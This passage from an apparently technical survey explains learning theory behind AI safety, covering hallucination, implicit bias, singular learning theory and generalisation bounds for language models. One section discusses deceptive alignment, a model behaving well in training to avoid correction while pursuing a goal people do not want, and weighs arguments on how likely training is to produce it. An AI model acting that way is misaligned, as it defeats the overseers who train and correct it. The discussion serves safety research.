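Foster and colleagues found that longer tasks did not make imitation noticeably worse in experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beamrider. But they gave the imitator the same network architecture as the demonstrator, so the class contained the demonstrator, and they rescaled rewards to keep R_max fixed. The results were less clear-cut in a text task that required closing brackets in the right order, because representing the demonstrator takes a larger network as the sequences grow.

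### Hallucination under a well-optimised loss

A model that imitates its demonstrators well, as measured by log loss, can also behave in a way they never did. One example is hallucination, in which language models sometimes generate plausible falsehoods. Suppose that people who are asked for someone's birthday give the correct date 90% of the time and otherwise answer "I don't know", and that one person's birthday is missing from the training data. For that person, the model with the lowest expected log loss answers "I don't know" 10% of the time and spreads the other 90% evenly over 365 dates, so almost 90% of its answers are false. A model that always answered "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but its log loss would be infinite because it would give zero probability to the dates that people give.

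Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a general theorem about base models, which have been trained only to predict text. They divide the plausible outputs into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text contains no errors. They then construct a classification problem in which half of the cases are valid training text and half are random errors from E. The language model serves as the classifier by accepting any output to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|. The theorem is

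rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − c.

Here c is the calibration gap, the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to the accepted outputs.

The proof writes twice the misclassification rate as the sum of the share of errors that the classifier accepts and the share of valid text that it rejects. The model gives every accepted error a probability above 1/|E|, so the first share is at most the probability that the model generates an accepted error. The second share differs by at most c from the total probability that the model gives to rejected outputs. Valid outputs contribute at most |V|/|E| to that total, and the rest is the probability that the model generates a rejected error.

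Training on log loss tends to make c small. If c is not zero, we can lower the loss by multiplying the probabilities of all accepted outputs by a suitable factor and then rescaling so that the total is still 1. So a model at a minimum of the log loss has c = 0, provided its class can express this change.

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which no pattern in the data can predict, the theorem implies that the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved this in a simpler setting in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). If that share is 20% and c = 0, the correction terms in the newer theorem lower the guaranteed minimum to 7.7% with a million training examples and to 18% with a hundred million.

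This result does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and reply "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would have a large calibration gap. Later training can also move a model away from calibration, as happened with GPT-4 after reinforcement learning. For true-or-false questions, |V|/|E| is 1, which makes the main bound vacuous, although a separate theorem covers multiple choice. The main theorem also weights every error equally, so a wrong birthday counts as much as a wrong drug dose.

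With error-free text, unlimited data and a large enough model class, the model with the lowest log loss matches the training distribution and makes no errors, so this is not a specification gap in the strict sense either. By the inequality for things a demonstrator never does, an error rate of 18% implies an excess log loss of at least 0.2 nats per answer. The loss is well optimised only in that the available data allow little improvement. But the choice of loss still determines what the model does when it has not learned a fact, and log loss favours a guess wherever people would usually have given an answer.

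Kalai and colleagues argue that later training often preserves this behaviour because most tests reward it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the expected score. They propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that answering raises the expected score only if the probability of being right is above t. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, and a model with an 80% chance of being right would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 by answering. (For t = 0.75 they give a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.) Like a calibrated loss, this scoring rule is chosen so that the intended behaviour gets the best expected score.

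### The target must already exist

All the positive results above assume that the intended loss, or a demonstrator who embodies it, is available. A spam filter's developers know that they want few errors, and a surrogate only makes that goal easier to pursue. In mathematics, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua observe, a sound proof checker can test for exactly the desired outcome, a valid proof of a stated theorem. Human drivers embody the intended loss only in part, since they make rolling stops. Foster and colleagues' theorem allows any demonstrator, good or bad, and limits only how far the imitator falls short of that demonstrator. When a task is too hard for people to demonstrate and nobody can write down its loss, developers may train on a reward learned from human judgements, but none of these theorems shows that a high learned reward implies a high U.

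## Which solution training finds

When a class contains several models with the same low loss, as in the sensor-alarm example, the model that developers end up with depends on how the training algorithm searches. Nearly all neural networks learn by some form of gradient descent. Let w be the list of all the network's weights and L(w) its training loss. The gradient ∇L(w) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and each step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

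w_{t+1} = w_t − η∇L(w_t),

where η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a single example or a small random batch.

### What convergence theorems guarantee

Suppose the gradient never changes by more than β times the distance the weights move. With η = 1/β, each step then lowers the loss by at least ‖∇L(w_t)‖²/2β. The loss cannot fall below its lowest value, L_min, so the decreases over T steps add up to at most L(w₀) − L_min. The smallest squared gradient along the way is therefore at most

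2β(L(w₀) − L_min) / T.

The gradient shrinks to zero, so if the weights converge, they converge to a stationary point, where the loss has zero slope in every direction. This point can be a global minimum, or it can be a local minimum or saddle point with a much higher loss.

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition rules out level places above the global minimum. It requires some μ > 0 such that, for every w,

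‖∇L(w)‖² ≥ 2μ(L(w) − L_min).

Combined with the decrease per step, this gives

L(w_{t+1}) − L_min ≤ (1 − μ/β)(L(w_t) − L_min).

If μ/β is 0.001, for example, the excess training loss falls by a factor of 1,000 in about 6,900 steps. The condition allows many global minima and does not determine which one the algorithm reaches.

Very wide networks meet a condition of this kind near their random starting weights. With enough neurons, each weight needs to move only slightly to fit the data, and over such short distances the network's output is almost linear in its weights. Simon Du and colleagues used this in 2018 to prove that gradient descent reaches zero training loss for a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer. Their proof needs a width that grows with the sixth power of the number of examples, so 1,000 examples require at least on the order of 10^18 neurons. Later proofs need far fewer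 neurons, but a network that stays this close to its starting weights hardly changes its internal features, while language models develop new features during training.

Current training breaks the assumptions in other ways too. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition fails even for a linear classifier with logistic loss if the classifier can fit all its data. Both the loss and the gradient then shrink like e^(−z) as the margins z grow, so the squared gradient becomes smaller than any fixed multiple of the loss. AISI sees a significant gap between typical training and its theoretical models, and lists momentum, learning-rate schedules and normalisation layers among the practices that theory has yet to explain. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes accurate analysis of the learning dynamics at a scale of trillions of parameters as an arduous mathematical challenge. In practice,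 large networks reach low losses without a proof. The more important gap for safety is that none of these theorems establishes which of several solutions with equal loss training will find.

### The maximum-margin theorem

Theorists know exactly which solution gradient descent finds in one simple case, a linear classifier trained with logistic loss on separable data. Data are separable if some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly, and there are usually infinitely many such choices. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that the direction of the weights converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. The loss has no explicit term favoring a large margin, so this tendency is called an implicit bias of the algorithm.

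Scaling up the weights of a classifier that fits the data always lowers the logistic loss, which never reaches zero, so the weights grow forever and only their direction can converge. Once the weights are large, an example with margin z contributes about e^(−z) to the gradient, so an example with a margin of 10 contributes nearly 150 times as much as one with a margin of 15. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary matter, and the weights become a positive combination of those examples, which is the condition that defines the maximum-margin classifier.

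This solution need not be the intended one. For example, suppose a model classifies chest X-rays from two features. Feature a is a sign of the disease and equals 1 or −1. Feature b shows which hospital took the image and equals 3 or −3. In the training data, every sick patient has features (1, 3) and every healthy patient has (−1, −3). A classifier that uses only a fits the data with a margin of 1. The maximum-margin classifier weights the features in the ratio 1 to 3 and has a margin of √10, or about 3.2. It gives a sick patient at the other hospital, with features (1, −3), a score proportional to 1 − 9 = −8, so it classifies the patient as healthy.

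Starting the model close to the intended solution doesn't prevent this. With starting weights of (3, −1) and a step size of 1, the model classifies all the training data correctly after one step, and it also gets the sick patient at the other hospital right. After about 170 steps it gets that patient wrong, although its training error has stayed at zero. If the hospital feature were measured in different units, so that its values were 1/3 and −1/3, gradient descent would converge to a classifier that gets this patient right.

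The convergence is very slow. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) proves that for any constant step size, even one large enough to make the loss oscillate, the loss falls like 1/t after t steps, while the distance between the direction and its limit shrinks only like 1/log t. At that rate, halving the remaining distance requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018) improved the rate to log t/√t for the closely related exponential loss by increasing the step size during training. They also showed that the maximum-margin result fails for some losses that decrease more slowly. A real training run stops after finitely many steps, so its solution may still be far from the limit.

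*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that a large margin helps to guarantee a low error rate on new data through standard generalisation bounds. Those bounds assume that the new data come from the same distribution as the training data, in which a and b agree. With noisy labels, the limit can be a poor classifier even on that distribution, as the results on early stopping showed. The theorem also covers very few neural networks. Soudry and colleagues extend it to a single trained layer of a deep network in a restricted setting, and Nacson and colleagues extend it to networks of any depth whose layers are all linear.

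### Simplicity and sample size

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory covers a much wider range of models, but it describes Bayesian inference instead of gradient descent. Bayesian inference starts with a prior φ(w) over the weights, and after n examples the posterior density at w is proportional to e^(−nL(w)) φ(w), where L is the average log loss. The probability of a region of weights is the integral of this density over the region, so a region can have a high probability because its loss is low or because it is large.

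The learning coefficient λ measures the size of the low-loss region around a minimum w\*. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is less than ε above L(w\*). As ε shrinks, V(ε) falls roughly like ε^λ, so a lower λ means a larger region. If the loss curves upwards in all d directions, λ is d/2. A direction in which the weights can move without changing the loss adds nothing to λ, and one in which the loss rises only as the fourth power of the distance adds 1/4 instead of 1/2. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of the loss (u + v)². Raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves this loss unchanged, so λ is 1/2 although there are two weights. A solution with a low λ is simple in the sense that the data constrain few of its weights.

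The factor e^(−nL) falls off quickly once the excess loss is above about 1/n, so most of a region's probability comes from weights with less excess loss than that. Their volume is about n^(−λ), and the region's total is therefore about e^(−nL(w\*)) × n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this total is the free energy,

F = nL(w\*) + λ ln n,

leaving out smaller terms. The region with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior probability.

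Because n grows faster than ln n, the preferred solution can change with the amount of data. The following example compares a simple solution (loss 0.51, λ = 10) with a complex one (loss 0.50, λ = 20).

| Examples, n | Free energy of simple solution | Free energy of complex solution | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 510 + 69.1 = 579.1 | 500 + 138.2 = 638.2 | Simple |
| 10,000 | 5,100 + 92.1 = 5,192.1 | 5,000 + 184.2 = 5,184.2 | Complex |
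| 100,000 | 51,000 + 115.1 = 51,115.1 | 50,000 + 230.3 = 50,230.3 | Complex |

The switch happens where n/ln n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss. Here that ratio is 10/0.01 = 1,000, so n is about 9,100. The omitted terms could shift this point.

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applies this comparison to a simple, misaligned solution and a complex, aligned one. Even if the aligned solution has the lowest possible loss, the posterior can favour the misaligned one until there are enough data. But if the two have the same loss, more data of the same kind only strengthen the preference for the simpler one. The odds in its favour grow like n raised to the difference in λ, so with the values in the table they would be about 10^30 to 1 at 1,000 examples and 10^40 to 1 at 10,000.

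It is unproven whether SGD makes the same choices, and Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, call the correspondence a hypothesis. Some evidence supports it. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe experiments by Liam Carroll and others in which small transformers first approached a general solution with a lower estimated λ, then moved to one with a higher λ that memorised the training tasks. This order matches the table, except that it unfolds over training steps instead of as examples are added. However, SGD cannot make the same choices in every case. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that λ stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates, such as a change of units, but in the X-ray example a change of units reversed gradient descent's answer.

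### Estimates of λ in trained networks

Wang and Murfet tested whether changing λ changes what SGD learns. They trained small transformers to judge whether a string of parentheses is correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order. A model could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting each kind of parenthesis. They used the omitted strings to test which rule each model had learned. Of 100 models trained on the original data, most learned to count, and average accuracy on the omitted strings was 31%.

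Wang and Murfet then estimated how each training example affects λ for the two rules. Adding more strings of a type that raised λ for the nesting rule, but barely changed it for the counting rule, led all 100 retrained models to count. Their average accuracy on the omitted strings was 0.4%. Adding a different type of string raised the average to 50%. Both rules give the same answer on every added string, so the training labels did not favour either rule. The strings in the second experiment were supposed to raise λ for counting, but they lowered it for both rules, and more for nesting. The added data may also affect SGD in ways unrelated to λ, so the experiment supports the theory but does not show that λ caused the change.

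The same paper applies the method to a language model with 3 million parameters, targeting the induction circuit, a group of components that continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed it earlier. Giving zero weight to the tokens most closely tied to this circuit almost entirely prevented it from forming, and doubling or quadrupling their weight made it form sooner. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) extends the approach to a reward model, which is trained on human judgements to score answers. The paper reweights the training comparisons to reduce biases such as a preference for long answers.

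For larger models, researchers estimate λ by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the loss rises nearby. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, did this for Pythia, a family of open language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They also rounded each model's weights to fewer and fewer possible values until its loss had risen by 0.5. Models with a higher estimated λ tolerated less rounding, as the theory predicts, and the relation was close to linear over a large range of training checkpoints (R² = 0.98). This suggests that the estimates measure something real about complexity. But nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer, and the estimates depend on the procedure's settings.

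Ji and colleagues measured 144 components of one of these models, Pythia-1B, at 154 points in its training. They found that the usual estimation procedure moves each weight by several times its typical size and changes the model's predictions, so the result no longer describes the trained solution. When they kept the noise small enough to preserve the predictions, the estimates at the end of training ranked the components in roughly the same order as the effect of removing each one on artificial strings of brackets (a correlation of 0.64), but much less so on natural text with brackets (0.16). Their approximation also did not settle on a single value of λ, since the number of directions it counted as constrained kept growing as they increased its resolution.

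Proofs about λ are still at an early stage too. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives only upper bounds, and for much simpler networks. So λ can help explain why small models learn one known rule instead of another, but it cannot yet show which solution a frontier model has found.

### The dispute over deceptive alignment

In the most serious version of the problem, a model behaves well in training for the wrong reasons. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines deceptive alignment as a system's deliberate pursuit of a long-term goal that it knows people do not want, including by disempowering them. Such a system can behave well during training to avoid correction, and would then have the same training loss as an aligned one. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the idea in *Risks from Learned Optimization*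 (2019), and Joe Carlsmith examined the arguments for it at length in *Scheming AIs* (2023).

According to the counting argument, a model with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to behave well during training if it understood that it was being trained. Many goals therefore lead to a low loss, but developers intended only a few of them, so training seems more likely to find one of the others. Carlsmith relies on a looser version that does not treat all goals as equally likely. In this version, the many ways to be deceptive make deception a serious possibility unless there is some specific reason against it. He put the probability of such deception at roughly 25% for goal-directed models that are capable of it and trained with standard methods.

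Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise. In the earlier image example, nearly all the behaviours that fit the training set do little better than guessing on new images, yet trained networks classify most new images correctly.

This refutes any argument that gives every behaviour equal probability. It does not show that deceptive solutions are unlikely. Good results on new images show only that training favours functions that work on more data of the same kind, and a deceptive model would also work on such data. The objection is weaker against a version of the argument that counts weight settings instead of behaviours, since a behaviour that many settings produce may be more likely.

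Simplicity is one proposed explanation of which solution training finds. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that human values may require many rules, exceptions and fine moral distinctions, while a strategy that satisfies the specification on most training inputs could use far fewer effective parameters. A deceptive model might need only a simple goal and the ability to work out that good behaviour serves it. But that ability adds complexity, because the model must recognise that it is in training and keep track of when to cooperate. A language model may also have already learned from its training text what people want, and a goal that refers to this knowledge could be just as simple.

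The kind of simplicity that training favours also matters. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that every predictor has some simplicity bias, because every predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length. Finding that neural networks prefer simple functions is therefore not enough for the argument, which needs deceptive solutions to be simpler by the particular measure that training follows.

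To prove the counting or simplicity argument, its supporters would have to show that SGD selects solutions according to a definite measure, such as the Bayesian posterior, and that deceptive solutions have more total weight under that measure than aligned ones. Under the posterior, if the solutions have equal loss, it would be enough to show that the deceptive ones have a lower λ. To rule out deception, Belrose and Pope would have to prove that training favours the intended behaviour even where the training loss does not distinguish it from the alternatives. The parentheses experiment shows that this cannot hold for every task and dataset, since most of the original models learned to count parentheses. But counting parentheses is a shortcut rather than a hidden goal, so the experiment gives little indication of how often deception would arise.

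Neither theorem exists. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* rates this route to deceptive alignment from very unlikely to plausible, depending on the model's inductive biases and how people deploy it. A low training loss shows only that the model is one of a set of low-loss solutions, and safety depends on which one training has found. Wang and Murfet could identify the solution because they knew both rules in advance and had held out the strings on which the rules differ.

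## Generalisation bounds for large networks

Whichever low-loss solution training finds, it is useful only if its loss stays low on new cases. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees this for a model fixed in advance. For a trained model, the classical approach is uniform convergence, which bounds the largest gap between empirical and population risk anywhere in the hypothesis class. If the class contains N models and the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ every model's gap is at most

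√(ln(2N/δ) / 2n).

A network with d weights of 16 bits each has 2^(16d) possible settings, so ln N is about 11d. The bound is below 1 only if there are at least 5.5 training examples per weight, and many networks have more weights than examples. Theorists therefore developed finer measures of a class than the number of its members, such as Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random labels.

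### Why uniform convergence explains little

In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten categories, after replacing the labels with random ones. The networks still reached zero training error. Random labels can't be predicted, so the error rate on new images was about 90%. A class of functions that can fit random labels perfectly has nearly the highest possible Rademacher complexity, which makes the generalisation bound based on it vacuous. Rademacher complexity does not depend on the real labels, so the bound is equally vacuous when the same network learns those labels and classifies most new images correctly.

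One possible reply is to restrict the class to the networks that training would produce from typical data. In 2019, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter constructed cases where even this fails. In a simplified version, each input consists of 100,000 noise values, with mean 0 and variance 1/100,000, and a signal that reveals the label. A linear classifier learns from 1,000 examples. Its weights on the noise are the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label, and the signal adds 0.5 to every margin.

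On a fresh input, the noise changes the margin by about 0.1 in either direction, so the classifier is almost always right. On a training input, the noise vector also matches its own copy in the weights, which raises the margin from about 0.5 to about 1.5. Reversing the noise in every training example, while keeping the signals and labels, changes the margins to about 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the classifier gets all 1,000 examples wrong.

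The reversed sample is as likely as the original because the noise is symmetric. A uniform guarantee that holds for nearly all samples must therefore cover this classifier on a sample where its empirical risk is 1 and its population risk is almost 0. So the bound on the gap between the two risks cannot be much below 1, although the classifier generalises almost perfectly. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a trained ReLU network. The example does not rule out one-sided bounds, which limit only how far the population risk exceeds the empirical risk, because on the reversed sample the empirical risk is higher.

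### Compression bounds

A more successful approach gives each model its own bound, which is tighter for models with a short description. Before seeing the data, developers choose a code that assigns every possible model a string of bits, with no string the beginning of another. The sum of 2^(−C) over all models, where C is a model's code length, is then at most 1 (Kraft's inequality). Apply the one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality to each model with a failure probability of δ × 2^(−C). The failure probabilities add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ every model satisfies

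population risk ≤ empirical risk + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

For example, suppose a model compresses to 8 × 10^8 bits, or 100 megabytes. With 10^10 independent examples, the added term is about 0.17. With 10^8 examples it is about 1.7, which makes the bound vacuous for a loss between 0 and 1. The number of weights does not appear in the formula.

In the random-label experiment, the bound correctly gives no guarantee. Recording 50,000 random choices among ten categories takes about 166,000 bits, so a network that has memorised them cannot generally have a shorter code, and the added term is at least 1.07. A network that has learned the real labels may have a much shorter code, because real labels follow patterns.

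The guarantee applies to the compressed model, which may behave differently from the original. In Nagarajan and Kolter's example, a developer could delete the noise weights and keep only the weight on the signal. The resulting classifier would have a very short code and an excellent bound, but it would differ from the original.

### The PAC-Bayes form

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this from a single model to a distribution over models. Let P be a prior distribution chosen before seeing the sample, and let Q be any distribution chosen afterwards. In a standard form for losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

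average population risk under Q ≤ average empirical risk under Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n).

If Q puts all its weight on one model and P gives that model probability 2^(−C), then KL(Q‖P) = C ln 2. This recovers the compression bound, apart from a small logarithmic term.

Spreading Q over many models can make the bound much tighter. If Q is the prior restricted to a region of weights, KL(Q‖P) is the negative logarithm of that region's prior probability. In singular learning theory, the low-loss region around a solution has volume of about n^(−λ), so the KL divergence is about λ ln n, leaving out constants. With λ = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 0.07, regardless of how many weights the network has. But this guarantee is for a network drawn at random from Q, while the compression bound covers the single network that developers deploy.

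Because P only has to be independent of the sample, developers can take an existing model as given and count only what they change. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies this to language models that evaluate answers, keeping the base model frozen and encoding only a small trained add-on. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) bounds the error of a prompt chosen for a fixed model. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has a code length of about 312 bits if every prompt is equally likely. At δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.10 with 10,000 examples but 1.05 with 100. With few examples, a useful bound therefore needs a prior that gives the chosen prompt a higher probability.

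### Bounds for language models

Language models create two extra difficulties. The log loss has no upper limit, and the tokens in a text are not independent. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, dealt with the first by mixing the model's predictions with uniform guessing. If uniform guessing has weight α and the vocabulary has V tokens, the loss varies by at most

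Δ = log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α) bits.

This range multiplies the square root in the compression bound. With V = 50,257 and α = 0.1, it is about 18.8 bits.

"Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models" counts each document as one example so that the examples are independent. Its dataset, OpenWebText, has nine billion tokens but only about eight million documents, so a useful bound required extremely compressible models. The paper's SubLoRA method generates all the weights from a random starting point and a much shorter list of trainable numbers. Only that list needs coding, since a random seed reproduces everything else.

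For a compressed GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, the bound was 12.12 bits per token. Uniform guessing has a loss of 15.62 bits, so any bound above that is vacuous. The compressed model's loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits, so the bound was fairly tight, but the model often wrote ungrammatical text. The same architecture trained normally had a held-out loss of 4.35 bits and a vacuous bound of 70.76 bits.

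Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead of documents as data points. For each token, they subtracted the model's actual loss from its expected loss given the preceding text. This difference averages zero whatever came before, so the running total is a martingale, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Azuma's inequality limits how large such a total is likely to be, as Hoeffding's does for sums of independent terms. With so many more data points, rounding the weights of an ordinary trained model provides enough compression.

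| Paper | Model | Compression | Bound, bits per token | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-2 design, 124 million parameters | SubLoRA | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-2 design, 849 million | SubLoRA | 12.01 | 15.62 |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-2, 124 million | Rounding after training | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-2, 774 million | Rounding after training | 10.47 | 15.62 |
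| Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 | LLaMA2, 7 billion | 2 bits per weight | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 | LLaMA2, 70 billion | 2 bits per weight | 6.14 | 14.97 |

(The 2024 paper's shorter table gives 6.39 for the largest model, but the full table gives 6.14 and lists 6.40 for the chat version.)

The 70-billion-weight LLaMA2 model predicts text better than the 7-billion-weight model but has a worse bound, because it takes more bits to encode. At 2 bits per weight, it takes 1.4 × 10^11 bits. With a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, the bound adds about 20 percentage points to the larger model's training error rate, compared with about 6 for the smaller model. The resulting guarantee is that the larger model's top choice for the next token is wrong at most 56% of the time, compared with 48% for the smaller model.

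Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, obtained a better dependence on code length by taking into account how much the loss varies from token to token. Let κ = C ln 2 / n be the code length per training token, in nats. Leaving out a negligible term for δ, their bound adds

κ ln V + s√κ + √(2κ) + rounding loss

to the training loss, where s measures the variation. The main term is now proportional to κ instead of √κ. They give an example with 20 training tokens per parameter, 3 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000, so that κ is about 1/9. The four terms are roughly 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1 nats, a total of 1.8. The older form would need about 2.6 nats for the main term alone. With a training loss of about 2 nats, the guaranteed loss is 3.8 nats, while uniform guessing costs 11.

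The bound was evaluated on Pythia models rounded to 4 bits per parameter, except the 12-billion-parameter model, for which the rounding failed. The bound improved as the models got larger. But if the numbers of bits and tokens per parameter are fixed, κ stays the same, so the two largest terms in the bound do not shrink as models grow.

Finzi and colleagues argued that the gap itself keeps shrinking, using an estimate of a model's information content from its training curve. They considered a sender who transmits the training text token by token while the sender and receiver train identical models on the tokens sent so far. The total length of the message is the sum of the losses during training. Subtracting the length of the same text when coded with the finished model leaves an estimate of how much the model learned. This estimate grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters,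 so κ would fall as models and datasets grow together. However, the subtraction relies on an estimate that is not a strict bound, and the resulting limits were worse than those from rounding at the sizes tested. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) derives a formal guarantee from the same kind of training-time code.

*Requential Coding* (2026) reports bounds that improve with model size even when the amount of data is fixed, but they apply to distilled "student" models rather than normally trained ones. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures a model's complexity by the number of internal features it uses, rather than by its bits. Its bounds are looser: 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small, compared with 15.62 for guessing, and 13.60 for Gemma-2B, compared with 17.97 for guessing. The GPT-2 bound was vacuous with 32,000 calibration samples instead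 of 200,000.

### What these bounds say about harmful outputs

The language-model bounds limit prediction loss on text like the training text. The token-level bounds are narrower. They apply only to contexts that appeared in the training data, with a new next token drawn for each, so they do not cover new contexts or text the model has generated itself.

Lotfi and colleagues argue that the quantity they bound predicts useful performance, because an estimate of it has a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. That correlation comes from four sizes of GPT-2. The bound itself gets worse from the smallest GPT-2 model they tested to the largest, while accuracy on other tasks mostly improves.

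Like the hazards in the driving example, rare harmful outputs barely affect the average loss, so we can learn little about them from even a very tight bound. Suppose one token in a million in the text is the first word of a reply to a request for weapon instructions, and the people in the text always refuse. Model A refuses 99% of the time and model B only 1%. Their losses on that token are 0.014 and 6.64 bits. If the models are otherwise identical, their average losses differ by only 0.0000066 bits, whereas the best bound in the table is 4.28 bits.

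To guarantee that a model refuses at least half the time, the loss on the refusal token must be at most 1 bit. Even if developers knew the loss on every other token exactly, the bound's added term would have to be below a millionth of a bit. With the square-root form of the bound and a loss range of 19 bits, this requires about 125 trillion tokens for every bit in the model's code. If people in the training text complied with requests the model should refuse, a lower loss would make the model more dangerous.

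Safety training can also raise the bound. The chat version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model, tuned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, has a bound of 4.54 bits, compared with 4.28 for the original. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that tuning for dialogue hurts next-token prediction. Users may still be better off with the tuned model, even though its certificate for prediction loss is worse.

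The compression bound holds for any bounded loss, so developers could instead set the loss to 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. For a model encoded in 8 × 10^8 bits, reducing the added term to 0.001 would take about 280 trillion independent outputs, each judged for harm. Testing on fresh data does not require so many outputs, because developers fix the model before drawing the data.

### Can anyone predict the number of safety mistakes?

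Online learning theory can bound a learner's total number of mistakes, rather than an average, without assuming any distribution over the data. The learner answers yes-or-no questions one at a time and hears the right answer after each. An adversary chooses the questions and the right answers, but at least one rule in a known class must fit all the answers. The Littlestone dimension of the class is the number of mistakes the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case.

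Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, apply this to chatbots. They represent each safe response as a rule specifying which tokens it contains, and count a mistake whenever the model departs from the safest response. Manurangsi and Rubinstein (2017) proved that, under a standard complexity assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Littlestone dimension to within a constant factor, even given a complete table of the class. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that nobody can efficiently predict how many safety mistakes a model will make. They see this as a benefit because attackers cannot predict the mistakes either.

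The hardness theorem is a worst-case result. It rules out a single fast algorithm that works for every class, and its proof builds difficult classes out of a graph-labelling problem. Many large classes are easy. For example, if each of a million responses consists of one token that no other response contains, the Littlestone dimension is 1, because the learner can answer "no" until its first mistake, which identifies the response. Spelda and Stritecky discuss safe responses generated by Manurangsi and Rubinstein's construction, but give no evidence that ordinary safety training produces a class of this kind.

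A useful upper limit is also easy to compute for any finite class. If the learner always gives the answer that most of the remaining rules support, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so a class of N rules allows at most log₂ N mistakes. For a million safe responses, the limit is 19 mistakes. A safety guarantee needs only this upper limit, although the true dimension may be much lower and is harder to compute.

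A language model is not the best possible learner, so even the exact Littlestone dimension would not determine how many mistakes it makes. Developers can estimate its error rate without the dimension by sampling restricted requests and counting failures. This estimate does not cover an attacker who searches for the worst request, but such an attacker does not need the dimension either. Spelda and Stritecky cite automated searches that find prompts that can break a model's safety training.

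Their experiments consist of six prompts about what follows from the hardness of computing the Littlestone dimension. They take a 13-token sentence as the safe answer and set the mistake bound to its length. When they gave GPT-4o the paper containing that sentence, the model began its reply with the sentence word for word. They report that they had predicted the mistake bound correctly, but by their own definition the model made no mistakes in reproducing the sentence.

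The hardness theorem rules out a fast, general-purpose algorithm that takes any list of safe responses and returns nearly the best possible mistake bound. Spelda and Stritecky's conclusion also requires proof that the classes produced by real safety training are hard, and that a real model's mistakes cannot be predicted in any other way.

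## When deployment differs from training

The generalisation bounds above cover new cases from the distribution that produced the training sample. Deployed systems also encounter other cases. For example, people use self-driving cars in new cities and ask chatbots questions that nobody asked during data collection. A difference between the distributions of training and deployment inputs is called a distribution shift. Let R_train(h) be a model's expected loss on the training distribution and R_dep(h) its expected loss in deployment. A guarantee on R_dep(h) requires an assumption that links the two distributions.

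### When no input becomes much more common

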